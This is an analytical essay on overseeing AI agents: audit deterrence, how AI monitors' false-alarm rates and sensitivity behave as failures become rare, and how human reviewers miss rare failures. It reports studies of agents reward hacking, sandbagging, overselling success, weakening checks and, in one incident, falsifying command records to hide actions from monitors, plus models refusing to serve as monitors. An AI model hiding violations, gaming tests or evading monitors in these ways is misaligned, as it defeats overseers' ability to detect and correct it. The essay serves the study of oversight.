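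If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate will deter every agent. The company then has to keep better records, make hiding harder or reduce what the agent gains, for example by giving it credit for stopping. If the agent can find out, with some effort, whether it will be audited, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that raising the penalty cannot lower. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, because an agent gains the most from knowing about them in advance.

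In their model, more auditing deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide it, so audits can detect a smaller share of their violations. A drop in detected failures may therefore mean that failures are rarer or that they are better hidden. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of training in which developers penalise each instance of cheating that a monitor detects. When a task is impossible and both cheating and hiding it take little effort, the penalties deter cheating only if detection is nearly certain. Hochberg too finds that rewarding an honest report that a task is impossible can avoid the problem.

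These results are about idealised agents, and Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that they are predictions nobody has tested in a working company. Becker's claim that severity can replace frequency has had one small test in AI training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model to please an automatic grader with known weaknesses. In a random share of cases, a better grader replaced the first grader's score and fined the model for any quality the first grader had overrated. The audits ranged from rare with large fines to frequent with small ones, while the expected fine stayed the same.

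| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |

If Becker's trade-off held exactly, all three would have worked equally well, but frequent audits with smaller fines worked better. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 71.4% of comparisons with a 20% audit rate and 67.2% with a 2% rate, barely more than the 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training process, in which a few very large fines dominate each update and make learning erratic. That problem would not affect an agent that already knew the odds, as the agents in Gans and Holden's model do.

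Random audits improved the answers about as much per audit as audits targeted at suspicious answers. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. This would happen if the model were learning to avoid audits, but chance could explain the difference from random audits. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The audit experiment measured the quality of chat answers from a model with fewer than two billion parameters, which is very different from testing for misconduct by a capable agent.

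Audits also can't deter a deployed model whose weights are fixed unless the company trains it on the results or tells it about the audits, and telling it may not do much. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. In half of the 600 trials, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65% to 86% of their trials. The notice about the auditor had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. In a later, exploratory run, Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and no model cheated in any of the 280 trials.

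Random audits also compete with alerts for reviewers' time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations, and finds that partial investment in detection can produce congestion instead of deterrence. A company short of reviewers should set aside hours for random audits before assigning the rest to the week's alerts.

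Auditing 2% of a million sessions by hand would take 125 full-time reviewers. Six could audit 0.1%, but in the example above the penalty would then have to be about 1,000 times the gain. The audits would also be one-twentieth as frequent as those that barely worked for Wang and colleagues. Frequent audits are much more practical during training, where a program can do the checking. In deployment, the stronger reason to pay people to audit at random is to learn how often the model fails and how much the monitor misses.

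## Do monitors improve as fast as the models they watch?

The tables so far assume that the monitor stays the same while the model improves. But companies replace their monitors too, often with newer AI models. If the false-alarm rate fell tenfold whenever the base rate did, precision would hold steady, reviewers would have a tenth as many alerts to read, and the excess of false alarms would be temporary.

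### The same transcripts a year later

The best comparison over time uses MALT, a dataset that the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) built to test its monitors. MALT has 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Reviewers checked 2,690 of them by hand. Of these, 1,014 were harmless and the rest contained behaviour such as reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, but it had to create the sandbagging cases by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then having another model edit mentions of the instruction out of Claude's reasoning.

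METR asked several models to rate each run for suspicious behaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about the most its staff could handle during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of the original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

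GPT-5 had also been METR's best monitor in 2025, so newer models can't explain the whole rise from 87% to 98%. Some of it must come from differences between the two tests, or from chance, since there were so few cases of reward hacking. A year of new models made almost no difference to how well monitors caught sandbagging. Some sandbagging may leave no trace in what an agent does, and METR's monitors caught less of it when they could not see the agent's reasoning.

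Precision at lower base rates hardly changed for either behaviour:

| Test, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 2025 | 87% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Reward hacking, 2026 | 98% | 17% | 1.9% |
| Sandbagging, 2025 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Sandbagging, 2026 | 80% | 14% | 1.6% |

Both tests held the false-alarm rate at 5%, so any improvement could appear only as higher sensitivity, which raises precision only slightly. A more useful test would measure how far the false-alarm rate could fall while the monitor still caught, say, 80% of failures. That rate might have fallen a great deal in a year without changing the table.

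Lowering the false-alarm rate also requires scores that vary enough for a company to set a useful threshold. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, and *PreAct-Bench* reports similarly polarised ratings from most of its models, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. If a monitor gives every suspicious session a 10, the company can't reduce false alarms by raising the threshold.

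OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson counted 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at scale, a precision of 40%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that precision requires failures in 3% to 4% of sessions. If only 0.1% of sessions contained a failure, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate and 98% sensitivity would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. But estimating a rate from a monitor's flags requires the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 3% of sessions contain reward hacking, and a company measures its monitor's false-alarm rate as 5% on MALT's 1,014 harmless runs. That measurement could be off by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the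 corrected estimate of the reward-hacking rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4.4%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same uncertainty would be more than ten times the rate itself.

### Do more capable monitors raise fewer false alarms?

No model met the standard that *PreAct-Bench* set for an assumed base rate of 8%, but two of the models it tested show how much a better monitor can help. Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed 32% and 27% of the unethical cases when answering without step-by-step reasoning. Their precision was 45% and 89% respectively, which implies false-alarm rates of about 7.4% and 0.8%. The larger model raised roughly a tenth as many false alarms and caught slightly more of the unethical cases. A company that switched from the smaller model to the larger one while its base rate fell from 1% to 0.1% would have kept its precision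 at about 9%.

Larger models did not always do better, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B raised few false alarms but missed 62% of the unethical cases, and it scored lower overall than the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Extra reasoning didn't always help either. Turning it on raised the larger Qwen model's miss rate from 27% to 52% and did not improve its precision.

A monitor can also raise fewer false alarms simply by flagging fewer responses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmless response and one showing misbehaviour such as insecure code, flattery of the user or gaming of an evaluation. Across most of the models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. If a company says its new monitor has halved the false-alarm rate, it should also report how sensitivity changed.

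Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether a more capable monitor can improve both rates at once. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without doing the work. Honest mistakes could also inflate the score, so a monitor could not detect cheating from the score alone.

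Kezendirane replayed each session to establish what the agent had done. Of 60 sessions, 14 contained an attempt to cheat, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. The remaining two involved a different trick and were left out of the comparison. Two AI monitors judged the same records under two different prompts, and a simple program with two fixed rules served as a reference:

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged |
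|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Depending on the prompt, the small Llama monitor flagged either too little or too much. Gemini was better at telling cheating from failure, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for Llama under the first prompt. With only 14 cases of cheating, Gemini's true figure could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93. One false alarm in 35 is consistent with an underlying rate as high as 15%. The fixed rules beat both monitors because Kezendirane wrote them for these two ways of cheating.

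A better agent might cause fewer false alarms, because it would have fewer honest failures. But this would not have helped the Llama monitor much. In a later experiment with the second prompt, the monitor flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. If every honest failure had been an honest success, its false-alarm rate would have fallen only from 42% to 35%.

The fastest progress has been in a related field, the checking of research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors AI models detected in papers on public policy rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, that rise multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 3.3, which offsets about a threefold fall in the base rate. The paper measured precision on an earlier model than the one that reached 99%, so its results don't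 show whether the newer model also raised more false alarms.

The newest models are not always usable as monitors. Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to review the records, though a different prompt might have worked. They also quote METR's warning, from its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A monitor with this weakness would be most likely to miss failures that the agent had explained away convincingly.

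### When the remaining failures are harder to see

A medical test can detect advanced disease well and early disease poorly, so its sensitivity depends on which patients take it. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A monitor's sensitivity may fall in a similar way as AI models improve, because developers tend to fix the obvious failures first, and the ones that remain are harder to detect.

Suppose the example monitor catches 99% of obvious failures and 54% of subtle ones. At a base rate of 1%, 8,000 of the week's 10,000 failures are obvious and 2,000 are subtle, so the monitor catches 9,000, and its overall sensitivity is 90%. The company then trains a better model that has only 1,000 failures a week, 950 of them subtle. The monitor catches about 560 of the 1,000 failures, a sensitivity of 56%, and precision falls to 5.3% instead of the 8.3% in the first table.

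The number of failures the monitor catches has fallen 16-fold, while the number it misses has fallen only about 2.3-fold, from 1,000 to about 440. A company that judged its progress by confirmed alerts would overestimate how much the model had improved.

Tests on different kinds of records suggest that sensitivity can vary this much. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models detected reward hacking in 5,021 responses and agent records from six datasets. The four strongest models that completed the whole test lost 25 to 28 percentage points of sensitivity on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps. These datasets also differ from the rest in their tasks, length and mix of behaviour, so subtlety may explain only part of the drop. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective at detecting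 unambiguous cases of reward hacking on programming problems, but a better model is likely to stop producing those cases.

Long sessions also make monitoring harder. Quan and colleagues left out records longer than 32,000 tokens, though agents' records can run to millions. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. As agents take on longer tasks, an unchanged monitor may catch a smaller share of their failures.

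Subtle failures can also fool the person who reads the alert. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) ran a benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. After skimming the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice thought the grader was faulty, but a closer look showed that it was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

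A hurried reviewer would have dismissed these alerts as false alarms. That would make the monitor's measured false-alarm rate too high and the model's measured failure rate too low. The company might then raise the alert threshold, which would hide more of these failures.

Agents that try to avoid detection make the remaining failures even harder to see. Gans and Holden, whose model predicts that violations will be better hidden when auditing is stronger, describe an example from the Hugging Face incident. Some of the agents found ways to make a record of their computer commands show different actions from the ones they had taken. A monitor that relied on such a record could not have caught them, however capable it was.

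A company can train its monitor on the failures it has already found, but this may not help the monitor catch new kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on up to 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless conduct, and it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples. Quan and colleagues had better results when they trained a detector on some datasets and tested it on another, with improvement on five of the six datasets they held out. But their datasets share many types of cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answers, so the detector may already have been trained on the kinds of cheating in a held-out dataset.

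Kezendirane's experiment used 25 additional sessions to test the monitors on an unfamiliar trick, in which a scripted agent raised its score by adding extra orders to its list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of these sessions. Its explanations usually described the extra work correctly but did not identify it as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 and, given the same evidence, none of 25 similar honest sessions. But all of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing orders. A reviewer who checked that claim would find it false and might close the alert.

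### The cost of verifying a low false-alarm rate

Developers need a large test to show that a new monitor has a very low false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, if it raises no alarms in 300 harmless sessions, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, as Axelsson's small network required, they need about 300,000 such sessions without an alarm.

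Most test sets for AI monitors are much smaller than this. For each set, the table shows the highest plausible false-alarm rate if a monitor flagged none of the harmless cases, and the precision at that rate, assuming 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% base rate.

| Test set | Harmless cases | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kezendirane's first 60 sessions | 44 | 7% | 1.3% |
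| *PreAct-Bench* | 500 | 0.6% | 13% |
| MALT, checked by hand | 1,014 | 0.3% | 23% |
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 1,505 | 0.2% | 31% |

A monitor with a perfect record on any of these test sets could still produce mostly false alarms in deployment. Actual monitors do worse, and the lowest false-alarm rate Quan and colleagues measured was 2.2%.

Larger test sets are expensive because someone has to check that the harmless cases are harmless. At $20 each, reading 300,000 sessions would cost $6 million. METR skipped this check for 8,229 of its runs and presumed them harmless, but it estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs and so appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6% on this set.

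When failures are rare, nearly all sessions are harmless, so the company can measure the false-alarm rate more cheaply by running the monitor on ordinary traffic and reading only the alerts. A session that raises no alert can't be a false alarm, so nobody needs to read it for this purpose. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about three false alarms in 300,000 sessions, and a person could read those in an hour. Most of the cost would come from running the monitor. At $2 a session, the price of the third layer in the earlier example, running it on 300,000 sessions would cost $600,000 for each new version.

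Some evidence from real traffic is encouraging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to search 8,600 real sessions for coding agents that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. The judges found severe cases of each in just under 2% of public sessions. In roughly 3,650 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, they found severe overselling in 0.1% and severe weakening of checks in 0.0%.

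Even if every severe verdict in Transluce's own sessions was wrong, the judges' false-alarm rate there was probably below 0.3% for each behaviour, far lower than the 5% in the MALT tests. The rate could be higher in the public sessions, which come from other users doing different work. The number of severe verdicts also doesn't measure how many cases the judges missed.

### Measurements that would settle the question

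A company could find out whether its monitors are improving as fast as its models by running two generations of monitor on real traffic from two generations of model. Comparing the old monitor's results on the two models would show whether the new model's sessions are harder to judge, and comparing the two monitors on the same sessions would show how much the monitor had improved.

Suppose the company takes 100,000 sessions from each model, and the false-alarm rate is 1% for the old monitor and 0.1% for the new one. Reviewers would have to read about 2,200 false alarms, which would take 550 hours and cost $44,000. Sensitivity would be harder to measure, because it requires random audits or realistic planted failures.

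None of the tests of AI agents described above has this design. OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents compared several reviewer models, but only on sensitivity. The closest comparison comes from Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which went from a false-alarm rate of 0.38% to refusing 0.05% of production traffic in one generation. This roughly eightfold improvement would hold precision steady through an eightfold fall in the rate of misuse if sensitivity did not drop. But misuse is usually visible in a single exchange. To answer the question for agents that work for hours, companies would need to publish each new monitor's false-alarm rate on real traffic from each new model, and the share of failures the monitor caught.

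## Do people stay accurate when real alerts are rare?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the person who opens an alert will recognise a real failure, however many false alarms came before. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s and found three problems with it. People's attention declines over a long watch, they miss rare things more often than common ones, and after enough false alarms they respond to an alarm slowly or not at all. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

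### Attention over a long watch

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand and responded to its occasional, irregular jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and later researchers found it in many kinds of tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection within half an hour of a monotonous task.

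There is much less evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database, but only four of people doing their jobs. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another, of 16 radar operators, found no decline.

Mackworth's signals also vanished in a moment, whereas the record of a session stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-rays. The vigilance decrement is therefore a bigger worry for someone who watches an AI agent live and must step in before it acts than for a reviewer of alerts, who can take a break when tired and come back to the same record.

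### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they have unlimited time to look. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

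Working radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

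The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. That should have made them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers there.

The effect seems to occur because people demand more evidence before they say a target is present and give up searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and answered sooner that there was no target. A reviewer who behaves this way might stop reading a long session before the step where the model went wrong, or read that step and assume it has an innocent explanation.

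In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but they were on average no worse at telling targets from other things. Radiologists and security officers were as susceptible as novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

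The radiologists' results don't quite match what a change in caution alone would produce. If caution alone had raised their miss rate from 12% to 30%, their false-positive rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10% under standard signal detection theory, but it fell only to 20%. Chance could explain most of the gap, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but so could a less thorough search.

Some extra caution is sensible, since the cost-based rule for thresholds also requires stronger evidence as failures become rarer. But reviewers judge the costs for themselves, and their view may be very different from that of a company that stands to lose $100,000 from a miss.

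The monitor's precision determines how rare real failures are among the alerts a reviewer reads. In the running example, precision is 48% at a base rate of 1% and 0.9% at a base rate of 0.01%, close to the two conditions in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers of AI sessions had the same miss rates as the participants in that experiment, they would recognise 93% of the failures the monitor flags at the higher base rate and 70% at the lower one. Even if the monitor's sensitivity stayed at 90% and someone read every alert, the monitor and the reviewers together would catch 84% of failures before the model improved and 63% afterwards.

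Reading text differs from searching an image, so these figures are only a guide. There is hardly any evidence for even better models, because most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues collected put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. But the effect gives the company another reason to add checks before a person sees an alert. If those checks raise precision from 0.9% to 41%, reviewers have fewer alerts to read and should also miss fewer of the failures among them.

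### When people stop responding

A person with alert fatigue may never look at the evidence. The best-known example is in intensive care units. Drew, Harris and colleagues (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

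Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the correct alarms needed no response either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. The evidence of harm comes mostly from investigations of individual deaths. In 2010 a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. US regulators and the body that accredits hospitals have attributed other deaths to it, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*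 says there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and no good evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. These cases show that people can fail to respond to alarms even when a patient's life is at risk, but a company can't use them to work out how many alerts its reviewers can handle.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope much better. Their radar system raises a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. Of the alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a real one or respond late. They had often started to move the aircraft apart before the alert.

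That last finding probably explains much of the difference. Controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge the situation without the alert. A nurse with several patients may be out of the room when the alarm sounds, and a reviewer of AI sessions usually knows nothing about a session until the monitor flags it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested student pilots who flew while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less with the alerts, which left them more time for flying, and they flew better.

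Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The controllers' alerts were also fairly reliable. About half were real, the same precision as the example monitor has at a base rate of 1%, so the results can't be extended to a system in which one alert in a hundred is real. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a rate that low in a West African system, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false.

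### Definitions that widen

People can also see more cases than there are when real cases become rare. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

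This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, and which of the two occurs depends partly on feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who learn after each case whether they were right become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. People who sort cases into categories without feedback tend to widen the category, perhaps because they take a long run of negative answers as a sign that they have been too strict. When people search an image for something, though, withholding feedback on average weakens the reluctance but does not remove it, and it doesn't reliably widen their definition of the target.

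An auditor of AI sessions does both kinds of task, first searching a long record and then deciding whether what the model did counts as a failure. Auditors seldom find out whether they were right, and they often judge matters of degree, such as how much exaggeration of success is acceptable. Their definition of a failure could therefore easily widen over a long audit.

Suppose that of every 10,000 sessions audited, 100 contain a clear failure and 200 contain borderline conduct. At first the auditors count 10% of the borderline sessions as failures. A year later, only 10 of every 10,000 sessions contain a clear failure and 200 are still borderline, but the auditors now count 40% of the borderline sessions as failures.

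| | Clear failures | Borderline sessions counted | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 of 200 | 1.2% |
| Second year, same standard | 10 | 20 of 200 | 0.3% |
| Second year, wider standard | 10 | 80 of 200 | 0.9% |

Clear failures have fallen by 90%, but the measured failure rate by only a quarter. The company would conclude that its model had barely improved. If it then trained a new monitor on these labels, the monitor would learn to flag borderline conduct and raise more alerts that managers consider false.

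Auditors who became too cautious would distort the trend the other way. If they missed three of the 10 clear failures and counted only four of the borderline sessions, the measured rate would be 0.11%, and the model would seem to have improved elevenfold. The company can check whether its standard has changed by mixing old sessions into the current queue without their dates or verdicts. Rereading 100 borderline sessions takes about 25 hours, and that many sessions is enough to reveal a change from 10% to 40% in the share counted as failures. The company may sometimes want a broader definition of failure, since it might reasonably expect more of a better model, but it should then relabel a sample of old sessions before comparing the two years.

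### People overseeing AI

Recent experiments show that people often miss an AI model's mistakes even when the mistakes are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had a fault that the checks did not catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. When they failed to fix it, they usually still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent about 11 minutes on the attempts in which they fixed the fault, compared with about six on the others.

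Two other tasks contained a fault that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, but the second result comes from six people, and the comparison involved different tasks. Overall, participants did no better on hidden faults after a visible failure than before it.

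Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11. The group with fewer requests stopped less of the overreach, by about 20 percentage points. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

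The people who got fewer requests weren't more careful, which they should have been if the number of requests were the main problem. But Yan's two groups also differed in other ways, and 18 requests are too few to wear anyone out, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue over months of use. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they click through familiar requests and become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that had access to users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

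Even experts miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors planted by the researchers and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

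Better displays may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed an agent's assumptions and its task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

Failures weren't rare in any of these experiments. Two thirds of the coding tasks contained a fault, as did about a quarter of the ratings and mammograms, and seven of Yan's 18 actions were unwanted. The results show that people rely too much on AI work that looks finished, but not how much worse people get when only one case in a hundred is real. Most participants were also checking work an agent had done for them, whereas a reviewer of alerts has been told that something may be wrong, which could make them more suspicious. A company could measure the effect of rarity directly by repeating the radiologists' experiment.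 It would slip known failures into its reviewers' normal queue over several months, then have the same people read them in a batch where half the sessions were real failures.

### Making rare failures seem less rare

The obvious remedies, such as making people slow down, have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers forced people to wait before answering, showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, or filmed them as they worked. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was a short period of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, in the middle of the normal work, and it also increased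 false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested this remedy again and compared it with planting extra targets throughout the task. In their study, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of them. A block of 50 displays with frequent targets improved detection of the real targets about as much as 50 scattered displays with a planted T did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Planting cases has the further advantage of measuring performance continuously.

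Airports already do this with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterwards that it was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how many threats they find. US screeners who fall below a monthly standard must retrain.

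Planted cases help people find only similar cases. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O but planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes similar to the letter planted most often, which may explain why. If a company plants only sessions in which a model lies about test results, its reviewers may get no better at noticing a stolen password. The company should plant many kinds of failure, including subtle ones, and add new kinds as it discovers them.

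### Planting cases in 5% of the queue

Suppose the company's ten reviewers read 1,600 alerts a week, drawn at random from the 10,089 that the monitor raises at a base rate of 0.01%. The company replaces 80 of them, or 5%, with sessions known to contain a failure. The other 1,520 contain about 14 real failures. If the reviewers miss 24 of the 80 planted failures, their estimated miss rate is 30%, but a single week's figure is imprecise:

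| Planted failures read by | Number read | Number missed | Plausible range for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reviewers in one week | 80 | 24 | 21% to 41% |
| All ten reviewers in four weeks | 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |
| One reviewer in four weeks | 32 | 10 | 18% to 49% |

After a month the company knows its reviewers' overall miss rate fairly well, but it can't reliably tell a good reviewer from an average one. It can also use the miss rate to correct its count of real failures. If reviewers find ten real failures in a week and miss 30%, there were probably about 14 among the alerts they read.

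Reading the planted sessions takes 20 hours and costs $1,600 a week. They also displace 80 ordinary alerts, so reviewers must recognise about 74% of failures, up from 70%, to find as many real ones as they would without planting. In two of Becker and colleagues' experiments, detection rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%. But a quarter of the displays in those experiments were planted, compared with 5% here, so the company may not gain enough to make up for the lost reading time. Planting may still be worth the cost for the measurement alone, because the company otherwise doesn't know how many failures its reviewers overlook.

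The measured miss rate will probably be too low. Planting raises the share of failures in the queue from 0.9% to nearly 6%, which should make reviewers more alert. Like OpenAI's tests on past incidents, planted cases also leave out the failures that nobody has noticed, which are probably harder to catch.

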